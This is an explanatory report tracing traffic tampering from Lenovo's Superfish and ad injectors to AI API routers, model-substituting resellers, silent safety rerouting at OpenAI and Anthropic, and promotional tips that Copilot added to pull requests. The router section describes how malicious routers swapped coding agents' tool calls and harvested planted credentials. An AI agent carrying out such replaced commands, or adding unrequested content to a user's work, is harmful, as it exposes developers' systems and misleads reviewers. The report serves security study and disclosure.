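A security researcher told Lenovo in September 2014 that the program had problems with HTTPS sites. In December Lenovo began installing a second version, which left encrypted sites alone and had no root certificate. But it kept shipping laptops with the first version and did not update those already sold. Researchers published both flaws on February 19, 2015. The next day US-CERT, a US government security agency, advised customers to remove the program, and around then Lenovo stopped shipping it. Shops were still selling affected laptops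 in June.

More than 750,000 people in the United States bought a laptop with VisualDiscovery, over half of them with the original version. Uninstalling the program left the root certificate behind, and customers needed a special tool to remove it. Some customers told the FTC of fraud on their bank accounts within months of the purchase. The complaint mentions these reports but does not show that the flaws caused the fraud.

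### The FTC and state settlements

Lenovo settled with the FTC and 32 states on September 5, 2017. The FTC charged that Lenovo had deceived customers by advertising shopping help without disclosing the interception, and had treated them unfairly by installing software that intercepted their communications without proper notice or consent. It also charged that Lenovo had failed to take reasonable steps to check the software's security.

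The settlement, announced that day by the FTC (2017), bars Lenovo from misrepresenting preinstalled software that injects advertisements or sends sensitive information to other companies. Lenovo must also run a security programme, with outside audits, for most of its preinstalled consumer software for 20 years. According to the FTC, the final order requires a customer's affirmative consent before any such ad-injecting software runs. The states received $3.5 million, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Connecticut Leads $3.5M Multistate Settlement with Lenovo* (2017). That is less than $5 for each laptop sold with the program in the United States, but far more per customer than Verizon paid over its header.

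Digital Trends reported that Lenovo denied wrongdoing and said it had removed the software after learning of the issues in early 2015. Lenovo settled, so no court tested the charges. But if the FTC's dates are right, Lenovo was warned five months before February 2015, and its decision to build a version without HTTPS suggests it understood at least part of the problem.

The two commissioners disagreed over whether Lenovo should also have been charged with failing to disclose the inserted advertisements. Terrell McSweeny thought it should, because the advertisements and slower browsing changed customers' experience of the internet. In *Statement of Acting Chairman Maureen K. Ohlhausen*, Ohlhausen (2017) replied that sellers need not disclose everything a customer might want to know. In her view, people expect advertising software to be intrusive, and Lenovo had disclosed the advertising, though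 not very well. The hidden interception was different because it disabled a basic safety feature of the browser.

Ohlhausen's distinction is a reasonable reading of deception law, which punishes silence only in limited cases, but it leaves out the harm to websites. The advertisements harmed a shop whose customers saw a competitor's pendants on its pages, no matter how well Lenovo had disclosed them.

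### Ad injectors in the browser

Lenovo's laptops were probably a small part of Superfish's business. In *Ad Injection at Scale*, Thomas, Bursztein and colleagues (2015) measured injected advertising from June to September 2014. Most of that period was before those laptops went on sale, and Superfish was already the largest injector they found.

The researchers put a script on some of Google's websites. It worked like the web tripwire of 2007, but it checked each page against a list of the links and scripts that belonged there and reported anything else. It didn't need an exact copy of the page, so it suited pages that change with each visit. Of about 102.6 million page views, 5.2% showed signs of ad injection. On an average day, 5.5% of the IP addresses that visited had at least one injector, which the researchers took to mean that tens of millions of people were affected.

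Injection affected 6.1% of pages that Google delivered over HTTP and 4.5% of those it delivered over HTTPS, so encryption made little difference. The gap may have come partly from tampering by networks and partly from software that could not open encrypted connections. Even if networks caused all of it, they would have altered only 1.6% of the HTTP pages, so software on people's computers was by far the larger source.

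Most of this software needed no false certificate. A browser extension is a small program that runs inside the browser, where the page is already decrypted. All the ad-injecting extensions asked for permission to change every page the user opened, and added a script that fetched the ads. Thomas and colleagues identified 50,870 such extensions, 38% of them malware, and 34,407 Windows programs that injected ads. Of the programs, 86% set up a proxy on the computer and the rest quietly installed an extension.

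The injectors paid other developers to spread their code. Superfish had 494 of these partners and appeared in 3.9% of all page views in the study. Advertisers often didn't know what they were paying for. In one test, the researchers searched Google for "Android" with an injector installed and clicked an inserted offer from the retailer Best Buy. The click passed through several intermediary companies before the browser reached Best Buy's site, where the injector covered the page with more advertisements.

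The study covered only Google's sites, and many of its authors worked for Google, which had a financial interest in the problem. But users objected to ad injection too. It was the subject of nearly a fifth of the more than 100,000 complaints from Chrome users that Google sorted in July 2014. The study's count may also be too low, because 31 of the 65 most common injection scripts hid from Google by refusing to load for anyone using a Google IP address.

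Google again enforced the limits on ad injection. The share of Chrome page views with injected ads fell in June 2014, around the time Chrome on Windows stopped accepting most extensions from outside Google's store. It fell again in late July, when Google began to enforce a rule against extensions that combine unrelated functions, such as a game that also inserts ads. After the researchers reported their findings, Google disabled 192 deceptive extensions with 14 million users in total. It still allowed extensions to inject ads if the developer disclosed it properly.

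Injectors were working on people's computers well before most of the web was encrypted. In 2007, readers' own software already accounted for most altered pages, and the earliest program in the study that contacted Superfish dated from September 2012. As HTTPS spread, pages could be altered almost nowhere except at the website or on the reader's device. A company that wanted to insert advertisements without the website's help therefore had to get onto the device.

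### Security products that open encrypted pages

Antivirus programs and company firewalls use the same method as Superfish for a better purpose. They scan HTTPS traffic for malware, which they cannot detect while the traffic is encrypted. The product or the employer's administrator adds a root certificate to the device, and the product then decrypts each page, inspects it and encrypts it again.

Durumeric, Ma and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* how a website can detect this. A browser names itself in a header, and each browser opens TLS connections with a characteristic set of encryption methods and options. If the header names Firefox but the connection opens in a way that Firefox never uses, something between the browser and the website has made the connection. The researchers applied this test to 7.75 billion connections.

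| Where they measured | Connections intercepted | Intercepted connections that became less secure |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox update servers | 4.0% | 97% |
| Popular shopping sites | 6.2% | 32% |
| Cloudflare, US connections | 10.9% | 54% |

These rates were more than ten times the earlier estimates. On the shopping sites, antivirus software accounted for 58% of the interceptions whose source the researchers could identify, and corporate equipment for 35%. Malicious or unwanted software such as Superfish accounted for about 1% of the intercepted traffic.

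An intercepted connection is only as secure as the product's own connection to the website, which the browser cannot inspect. The researchers tested 12 corporate products and 20 programs for personal computers, and 29 of the 32 weakened security. Microsoft's Threat Management Gateway and the parental-control program PC Pandora made the same mistake as Superfish and did not check websites' certificates at all, so people who had installed them for protection against dangerous sites lost the browser's warning about fake ones. After the study, US-CERT warned organisations that inspecting HTTPS traffic could make their networks less safe, as The Register's *Are you undermining your web security* (2017) reported.

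The security industry continued to intercept HTTPS connections. Virus Bulletin's *Security products and HTTPS* (2017) argued that an organisation may intercept its users' connections if it does so well and the users have another way to reach a website, such as their own phones. It rejected interception by governments because people cannot avoid it. Lenovo's customers could have avoided VisualDiscovery by using another computer, but most had no reason to, because their browsers showed every page as secure.

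## API routers that rewrote the commands of AI agents

VisualDiscovery needed its own root certificate on a customer's laptop to alter encrypted pages, but an API router needs nothing on the developer's machine because the developer has told the agent to send its requests to the router. In April 2026 Liu and colleagues published the first systematic study of what routers do with this access, and found nine that replaced AI agents' commands with malicious ones.

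### The market for routers

Developers use routers for convenience, lower prices and access in countries where providers restrict it. Businesses also want to depend less on any single model maker, as Capelouto noted in *OpenRouter challenger closes seed round* (2026).

OpenRouter describes itself as the largest of these services. OpenRouter (2026) reported in August 2026 that it processed more than 10 trillion tokens a day for over 10 million developers and companies. Riley (2026), in *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter in reported $7.5B deal*, reported that it keeps about 5% of what they spend on models and that its revenue in March was nearly $50 million a year. Customers were therefore spending around $1 billion a year through it. The payments company Stripe agreed in August to buy OpenRouter, which investors had valued at $1.3 billion in May. Press reports put the price at $7 billion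 to more than $8 billion. Stripe (2026) announced in November that it had completed the purchase.

Some organisations run their own router. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) names LiteLLM as the dominant open-source router, with more than 240 million downloads of its ready-made version. Many of these downloads probably come from automated systems that fetch a fresh copy for each run.

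Resellers use other open-source routers as templates. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026), a blog post about the Liu study, describes thousands of sellers on Chinese shopping sites such as Taobao who offer access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which customers in China cannot easily buy directly. Some sellers have more than 30,000 repeat purchases, yet they are anonymous, and a customer who suffers a loss has nobody to hold responsible.

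### How the study tested 428 routers

Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 paid routers from Taobao, the second-hand marketplace Xianyu, and online shops hosted by Shopify. They collected another 400 free routers from public communities. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post that draws on the study's full text, sets out the procedure:

1. The researchers opened an account with the router and connected a coding agent to it. The agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage malicious code can do.
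2. They gave the agent programming tasks that normally involve running commands, installing packages and changing files.
3. The agent carried out every tool call that the router returned, while the researchers watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and programs.
4. A separate analysis agent reviewed the suspicious cases and sorted them into harmless changes, possibly malicious ones and confirmed malicious ones.

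The researchers also sent bait through the routers. One kind was a working credential for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, which they monitored for use. Another was the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small amount of Ethereum. Anyone who read the traffic could copy and try them.

Liu and colleagues counted a router as injecting malicious code only if it replaced a command or package with one that an attacker controlled. A model's answer has no fixed original to compare it with, but this strict definition let them look for commands that would not belong in an unaltered answer. The definition excludes milder changes, such as a sentence that recommends a paid product, so the study cannot show how common those were.

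### Nine routers with malicious commands

| What the researchers observed | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Someone used a planted cloud credential afterwards | 0 | 17 |
| Someone emptied a planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

The agents had no way to recognise the malicious commands. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* found no major provider that signed its tool calls, so an agent could not verify that the command it received was the one the model had written.

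Two of the free routers injected code only under certain conditions, so a developer who tried one briefly might have found nothing wrong. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that other routers in the sample may inject code under conditions that the tests never met, so nine is a minimum.

A router can steal a credential without altering anything. It copies the credential as it passes through, and the developer still receives exactly the answer the model gave. The study counted a cloud credential as used if someone tried it on AWS after it had passed through the router. This does not prove that the router's operator stole it, because, as *The Cost of Proxies* points out, the credential could have leaked from another company further along the route. The same uncertainty applies to the emptied wallet, which cost the researchers less than $50.

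The measurement covered only the routers, so it does not show how often such commands harm developers in practice. Fu and colleagues tested four widely used coding agents against 400 malicious changes of their own. Without additional safeguards, none of the agents blocked any of the changes. The experiment did not measure how many developers receive malicious commands.

### What the sample leaves out

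Liu and colleagues sampled the cheap end of the market. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language shops and communities, and most of the free ones used one of two open-source templates. They did not test OpenRouter, the gateways that employers run for their staff, or the model services of large cloud companies. We can therefore infer very little about those services from the 2% malicious rate among routers from public lists.

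The paid sample is also small. Even if the 28 routers had been chosen at random, finding one malicious router would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%. The result shows that a paid router can still alter commands, but not whether paid routers are safer than free ones.

The Liu study also does not estimate how many people were affected, because it counts each router once, regardless of how many customers it serves. It found that about one router in 48 injected malicious code. In the 2007 measurement of web pages by Reis and colleagues, about one address in 3,100 received injected advertising. The router rate is about 65 times as high, but that does not make the problem 65 times as common, because the Liu study counted sellers and the 2007 study counted readers.

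### Routers behind other routers

A router may buy its own access from another router. In one of the study's examples, a Taobao seller uses credentials from a larger reseller, which sends its requests through OpenRouter, which passes them to the company that runs the model. All four can read and change the request and the answer. The developer has dealt only with the Taobao seller and cannot see the others. If the larger reseller alters a command, the Taobao seller passes it on without knowing it was changed.

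Liu and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether outsiders could get into such chains. In the first, they posted one of their own OpenAI credentials on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups that router operators frequented. Other people used it to generate 100 million tokens, including in more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The researchers could not always tell whether the credential was being used by a router operator, an unrelated person or a longer chain of resellers.

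In the second experiment, the researchers set up deliberately insecure routers on 20 domains and 20 other internet addresses. These decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses. Some of these attempts were probably automated scans, but the decoys also ended up relaying traffic for other people's agents. They handled about 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines.

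Liu and colleagues could have inserted commands into all 440 sessions. In 401 of them, the agent was set to run commands without asking its user for approval, so an attack would not have depended on the user failing to notice a command. The people in those sessions had almost certainly never heard of the researchers' routers. The researchers kept only aggregate figures and hashes, which are scrambled codes computed from the data.

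OpenRouter processes 2 billion tokens in about 17 seconds, so the decoys carried a tiny share of all router traffic. Their users, whose requests had ended up on insecure or unauthorised routes, may also not be typical in how often they let agents act without approval. The experiment is better evidence that these chains exist than of how common they are.

It also suggests that some access is cheap because the seller uses a leaked credential or somebody else's insecure router, and therefore pays little or nothing for the model. *The Cost of Proxies* contrasts this with established services, which can offer low prices because they buy in volume. Customers cannot tell from the price alone which explanation applies.

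### The LiteLLM compromise

Even a well-run router depends on software that other people wrote. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used. Attackers had compromised Trivy, and this exposed a credential for publishing new versions of LiteLLM. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the incident to a wider campaign that began with Trivy on March 19 and reached the package of another company, Telnyx, on March 27.

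The malicious versions searched computers for passwords, cloud credentials and other keys and sent them to a server outside LiteLLM's control. Developers and automated systems downloaded these versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI received the first report after 1 hour and 19 minutes and blocked the package 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's figure is probably more reliable because PyPI controlled the downloads.

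The malware spread quickly because 40–50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version automatically. It did not affect customers of LiteLLM's hosted service or organisations that used its official ready-made version, which specifies exactly which packages to install.

Liu and colleagues cite the incident as an example of large-scale command injection, because anyone who controls a router's software can change every tool call that passes through it. That danger was real, but PyPI and LiteLLM describe only credential theft. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* repeats the study's explanation that the attackers used "dependency confusion", a trick that makes an installer fetch the wrong package. PyPI's account contradicts this, because people who installed the malicious versions had asked for LiteLLM and received a release published under its name.

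An organisation that runs its own router avoids anonymous sellers, but it collects the credentials for all its providers in one place. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* describes a flaw that LiteLLM fixed in August 2026. The router was supposed to keep the organisation's provider credentials from ordinary users, but before the fix, any logged-in user, such as an employee or contractor, could make it send those credentials to an address of their choice.

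### How the routers differ from carriers

A reader could ignore an inserted advertisement, but an agent may run a malicious command before anyone has read it. Advertisements earn very little per view, so a carrier had to alter many pages to make money, which made discovery more likely. But a single cloud credential or wallet can be valuable enough that the operator of a malicious router needs only a few victims and can leave everyone else's answers unaltered.

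Customers discovered several of the carriers' changes because something looked wrong on a screen, while researchers found the malicious routers by planting bait and running hundreds of agents in sandboxes. Few developers could do that before choosing a router, and even a careful test can miss a router that acts selectively, as two of these did.

The carriers were also few and easy to identify. House members could write to 33 companies and ask what they did with customers' traffic, and the FCC could make Verizon accept a compliance plan. Neither approach would work well against thousands of anonymous sellers, who can close one shop and open another under a new name. Shopping sites could remove a seller, but they would first need evidence that the seller had altered commands.

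Large routers have more in common with the carriers. OpenRouter has a known owner and a valuable business to lose, which makes it unlikely to insert malware deliberately. But BT, Comcast and Verizon were well-known companies too, and they altered traffic in ways they thought they could defend. If a large router misuses its position, it will more likely do so for commercial reasons, such as favouring a model that earns it more. OpenRouter promised its customers that its routing would still depend on "what's best for you, the user" after the sale to Stripe. Customers would find it hard to verify that promise from the answers they receive.

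Developers choose their router and can leave it by changing a setting, whereas many Verizon customers were under contract or had few alternatives.

This freedom of choice has limits. A developer in China may have to choose between an anonymous reseller and no access to a particular model. Developers also don't choose the companies behind their router. Customers of WOW! were in a similar position in 2008, when their internet provider sent their traffic through NebuAd, a company most of them had never heard of.

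## Resellers and platforms that answer with a different model

The malicious routers in the Liu study inserted commands into answers, and researchers could detect those commands. Model substitution inserts no text, and the other model's answer may look reasonable. *API-TAIL* (2026) proposes a statistical test for sellers who substitute a model for only some requests, and points out that no single response reveals the substitution.

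Some resellers advertise an expensive model and answer with a cheap one, but substitution is not always fraud. Companies that host freely available models sometimes run them badly without knowing it. Platforms such as ChatGPT move requests between their own models to save money or prevent harm.

### Resellers that advertise one model and serve another

In countries where OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell access, many researchers use unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, call these services shadow APIs. A shadow API sells access to well-known models using its own credentials, bypasses regional restrictions, and does not document where it sends customers' requests. OpenRouter does not count as one, because it discloses its routing.

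The researchers looked for such services in the published code of papers from two 2024 AI conferences. Of 92 projects that used a language model through an API, 21 sent requests to at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched other code for the same addresses, which brought the total to 17 services and 187 papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services.

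Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested three popular services. They requested eight models through each and compared the answers with those from the models' official APIs. One of their methods was fingerprinting, in which they sent a model a set of chosen questions and looked for the known model whose answers matched most closely. In 11 of the 24 combinations of service and model, the closest match was not the model the service had advertised.

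Four of the 11 resembled much smaller open models, such as Qwen2.5-7B in place of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. In two more, DeepSeek's ordinary model seemed to be answering in place of its reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. One resembled an older release of the advertised model. The other four resembled a larger or newer model from the same company, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. That probably wouldn't save a seller money, so some of these mismatches may have been mistakes by the seller or errors in the test.

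The fingerprinting method wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions on six services the researchers set up themselves. It may be less accurate on real resellers. Two sellers' versions of GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics competition. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such a small model should have done far worse. The sellers may have mixed several models, or the method may have detected a real difference but named the wrong replacement.

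A matching fingerprint did not guarantee good answers either. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three resellers, but its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 84% through Google to about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have switched off or cut back the model's reasoning to save money. A shared supplier or technical fault is also possible, because the three resellers' results were so similar.

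Customers saw a model's name and a price, but the price was a poor guide to which model they were getting. One reseller charged OpenAI's full rate for the model it sold as GPT-5, which resembled GLM-4-9B. Another charged 9% more than OpenAI for the model it sold as GPT-4o-mini, which resembled Qwen. Across the 24 cases, higher prices did not go with better accuracy, though 24 is too few to rule out a modest link. Because the researchers chose the three services for their popularity and range of models, the 46% failure rate is not an estimate for the whole market.

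Substitution can also distort AI safety research. When Zhang and colleagues tested one method of tricking models into giving harmful answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash received a harmfulness score of 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers. A researcher using a reseller would have underestimated how well the attack worked on Google's model.

### The profit from substituting one answer in five

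Suppose a reseller charges $10 per million tokens for a model that costs it $8, but secretly answers a fifth of requests with one that costs it $1. These figures are illustrative, and the example assumes all requests are equally long.

| Per million tokens | Advertised model only | Cheaper model for a fifth of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Average cost | $8.00 | $6.60 |
| Profit | $2.00 | $3.40 |
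| Profit margin | 20% | 34% |

The average cost with substitution is 0.8 × $8 + 0.2 × $1 = $6.60. Profit rises by 70%, although four out of five answers still come from the model the customer paid for.

The reseller could also use the saving to attract customers with a lower price. At $8.60 it would still earn $2 per million tokens, while an honest competitor that matched the price would earn 60 cents. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a market for lemons, economists' term for one where buyers cannot recognise quality, so honest sellers struggle to charge for it.

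A reseller that substitutes a fifth of requests can choose which ones. Easy questions are the safest choice, because the cheap model will probably answer them well. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest seller might also recognise test questions and use the genuine model for those. Many ad injectors did something similar by not loading for visitors from Google's addresses.

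### The same open model at different hosts

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so any company can run the model and sell access to it. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that publishes the Kimi K2 models, received many complaints that the same model behaved differently depending on which company ran it, particularly when making tool calls.

Moonshot sent 4,000 requests to each host and compared the results with those from its own service. It measured how often a host's model made tool calls in the same situations as Moonshot's, and what share of the calls had the required format. An agent usually cannot carry out a call in the wrong format. The table shows some of the format results from Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* for November 15, 2025. The last two rows cover free programs that companies can install to run models on their own machines.

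| Host or program | Valid tool calls, Kimi K2 0905 | Valid tool calls, Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 100% | 87% |
| AtlasCloud | 72% | 96% |
| Together | 72% | 85% |
| vLLM | 76% | 87% |
| SGLang | 73% | 96% |

A host could do well with one model and badly with the other. Some hosts also differed in how often they called tools. Compared with Moonshot's versions, Nebius's K2 0905 made about half as many tool calls, and Chutes' K2 Thinking made nearly twice as many.

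One possible cause is quantisation, which stores a model's parameters with fewer digits to reduce memory use and running costs. Hosts can do this openly, and mild quantisation may do little harm. But a customer who expects 16-bit numbers and gets 4-bit ones has received a cheaper product. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that outsiders could detect such a downgrade in a small model, but only if they asked suitable questions.

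Ordinary software faults can do at least as much damage. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that the official K2 weights produced 218 valid tool calls on vLLM, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's service. The software had left out the marker for the start of the model's answer, so the model often continued the user's text instead. vLLM also garbled some empty messages and threw away calls whose identifiers had a slightly unusual form.

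After Moonshot corrected the model's files, valid calls rose to 1,007 out of 1,325, or 76%. Some of the remaining failures were calls to tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's own service prevents this with an extra component that vLLM lacked.

A host that scored about 72% may therefore have been running the full model on similar software. AtlasCloud, Together and two other hosts had K2 0905 scores within five points of vLLM's and SGLang's, which makes this explanation more likely than heavy compression. Moonshot's test cannot show which explanation is right, because it measures the result and not the cause.

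Moonshot AI reports in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that it traced a significant portion of complaints about another model, K2 Thinking, to incorrect settings for how randomly the model chooses its words. Moonshot now enforces the right settings on its own service. It also gives hosts early access to new models and has published most of an expanded set of tests for faults in long answers and image handling as well as tool calls. Moonshot competes with the hosts it grades, but they can run the published tests themselves and dispute a bad result.

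All these hosts sold K2 under the same name, so a customer who chose by price or speed had no sign that the hosts differed. Moonshot's public table named the hosts and gave their scores. A duty to disclose would help less here than with a dishonest reseller, because a host cannot disclose a fault it hasn't found.

### How OpenAI rerouted conversations

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT with an automatic router, which chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee, so OpenAI saves money whenever a cheaper model can answer. But the router broke soon after the launch, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result, according to Information Age. Fortune (2025) reported that users also missed the older models they had grown attached to. OpenAI let paying customers return to one of them, GPT-4o.

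OpenAI soon had another reason to reroute requests. On September 2, its *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, would go to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models had followed its safety guidelines more consistently.

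Later that month, users who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that some answers seemed to come from another model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then said on social media that OpenAI was testing a safety router. It worked one message at a time and covered "sensitive and emotional topics", a much wider category than acute distress. Turley added that "ChatGPT will tell you which model is active when asked" (statement reproduced in Willison, September 28, 2025).

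Users could therefore learn about the switching from a blog post published weeks earlier, or by asking, but they got no notice when a switch happened. The Decoder reported one user's analysis, which found that the router also sent harmless personal messages and questions about the model's own personality to a different model. Paying customers could not turn the routing off. One called the model menu "basically UI theater" in a comment quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*.

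OpenAI had a serious reason for the policy, since a bad answer to someone in crisis can contribute to a death. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported in October that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. That improvement to ChatGPT's default model supports using a better model for these conversations, but does not show that users were better off without a notice.

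In February 2026, OpenAI also switched some Codex users to an older model because their activity looked like a possible cyberattack. One subscriber noticed that the agent was slower and its answers were different, turned on its logs, and saw that GPT-5.2 was answering instead of the newer GPT-5.3-Codex. He posted the log in a Hacker News question, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). In a statement quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI said it planned to add notifications.

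*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that by the end of April, Codex displayed a notice when it switched models, and the API's response named the model that had answered. Users could also verify their identity to regain access. The paper describes dozens of reports from developers whose legitimate work had triggered the switch. Developers need to be told about a switch to report such errors.

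### Claude Fable 5: visible and hidden safeguards

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of a model whose hacking and biology skills it considered dangerous. Separate AI systems called classifiers checked each request. If they detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic explained this in its launch announcement and said users would be told whenever it happened. It estimated the classifiers would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions and admitted they would catch harmless requests too.

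The announcement did not mention a further safeguard for requests for help with building advanced AI models. Anthropic disclosed it in a 319-page technical document released the same day. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* preserves the original wording, which said the safeguard "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective, for example by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or slightly retraining it. Anthropic was concerned that Fable 5 could help other developers build equally dangerous models without similar protections.

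Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that researchers objected within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic was using its best model for its own AI research while weakening it for other people's.

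The critics had good reason to object even though the percentage was small. A researcher who received poor advice about training a model could not tell whether the idea was bad, the model had made an ordinary mistake, or Anthropic had weakened the answer. Researchers would have had the same doubt about many answers that Anthropic had not altered.

Anthropic apologised and dropped the hidden method the next day. Willison (2026) gives its explanation in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard to find out what triggers it, so making one robust takes time. It had wanted to release the model quickly, and a hidden safeguard could be narrower and catch fewer harmless requests. It now called its choice "the wrong tradeoff". Requests about building advanced AI would visibly go to Opus 4.8, like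 the others. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this category of restriction.

On June 11, Anthropic revised its *System Card* (2026), the technical document that had described the hidden safeguard. According to the revised version, the web, desktop and mobile apps switch models automatically and name the model that handled the request. Developers using the API receive a refusal with a reason, unless they have chosen to let another model answer, in which case the response records the switch. This helps software that might otherwise treat the weaker model's answer as Fable 5's.

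Rerouting still inconvenienced users even when they could see it. When Fable 5 returned on July 1 after a suspension under US export controls, its stricter cybersecurity classifier flagged harmless programming requests more often, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The classifiers also read files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch to the weaker model. The conversation then stays on that model until the user changes it back.

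But users can see the switch and respond to it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains how to turn off automatic switching so that a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. Users can then reword the request or send it to another model themselves. Where Anthropic charges by usage, it bills an answer from Opus at Opus's rate, not Fable 5's. It does charge for some of the blocked requests.

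### Whether rerouting needs to be silent

Rerouting can benefit users in ways that don't depend on hiding it from them. A simple question doesn't need the most expensive model, and a smaller one often answers faster. On dangerous subjects, an answer from a weaker model is usually more useful than a refusal. Anthropic would probably have released Fable 5 to the public later if it could not have rerouted risky requests.

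Secrecy may help against people trying to get round a safeguard. Someone planning a cyberattack can reword a request until the notice stops appearing, whereas a quietly weakened answer might waste that person's time. Yet Anthropic's visible cybersecurity safeguards held up well in testing before the launch. In more than 1,000 hours of an external bug bounty, nobody found a universal jailbreak, which is a way to unlock a whole range of forbidden behaviour. Britain's AI Security Institute did make progress towards one.

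A notice that the model has changed might also feel like a rejection to someone talking about suicide. A small label on the answer would avoid most of that, and the service could explain its general policy in the settings.

Users who aren't told that a different model answered lose more than a better answer, because they can't report a mistaken switch, try another service or discount the result. Publishing the policy elsewhere is a poor substitute for telling them, as Comcast's customers found when they had to trace its pop-ups to a technical document. OpenAI and Anthropic could label rerouted answers and still reroute, but a reseller that disclosed its use of a cheaper model would have trouble charging the full price.

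## Promotional text in AI output: Copilot's pull-request tips and chatbot advertising

Unlike model substitution, promotional text is visible in the output, but readers may not realise who put it there. In March 2026, developers found that GitHub's Copilot had been adding product recommendations to text that seemed to be their own. Seven weeks earlier, OpenAI had begun showing labelled advertisements below ChatGPT's answers.

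### A typo fix with a promotion attached

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, hosts software projects. A developer who wants to change a project's code opens a *pull request*, which contains the proposed change and an explanation for reviewers. Copilot's coding agent can also open pull requests. When someone asked it for help with an existing pull request, it used to open a second one on top of the first. On March 24, 2026, GitHub announced that Copilot could now make the changes directly in the existing pull request when asked, according to Windows Latest.

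Six days later Zach Manson, a developer in Melbourne, reported that a colleague had asked Copilot to correct a typo in a pull request. Copilot fixed the typo but also added a lightning-bolt emoji and a sentence to the description, recommending that people start Copilot tasks "from anywhere on your macOS or Windows machine" with Raycast, a productivity app. The app's name was a link. Manson called the addition "horrific" and wrote that he had expected something like it eventually, but not so soon (Windows Central, *Microsoft denies injecting ads into GitHub pull requests*, 2026).

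A search of GitHub found the same sentence in more than 11,000 pull requests. The source text of these descriptions also contained a hidden comment, "START COPILOT CODING AGENT TIPS". According to heise online's *Advertisement or tip?*, the news site Neowin found similar tips in about 1.5 million pull requests. Some promoted Copilot's connections to Slack and Microsoft Teams, and others suggested starting Copilot from code editors. A commenter on pavo-etc's thread *Copilot edited an ad into my PR* pointed out that the tips had been appearing since May 2025, when GitHub released the coding agent.

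The identical wording and the hidden comment suggest that ordinary software inserted prepared text, not that the model composed the recommendation. The comment also made the tips easy to count, because anyone could search GitHub's public pull requests for a fixed phrase. Nobody outside the company can search private chatbot conversations this way.

### GitHub's two explanations

GitHub turned off the tips on the day of Manson's report. Tim Rogers, who worked on the coding agent, wrote on the forum Hacker News that the tips were meant to teach developers new ways to use the agent. He called them "the wrong judgement call" and promised GitHub would not do something like this again. Martin Woodward, GitHub's vice president of developer relations, wrote on X that the tips had been acceptable in pull requests that Copilot itself created, but became "icky" once Copilot could add them to any pull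 request it touched.

In a statement to the press, Woodward put more emphasis on a fault, saying that a "programming logic issue" had made a tip appear in the wrong context. He also said that GitHub did not include advertisements and had no plans to.

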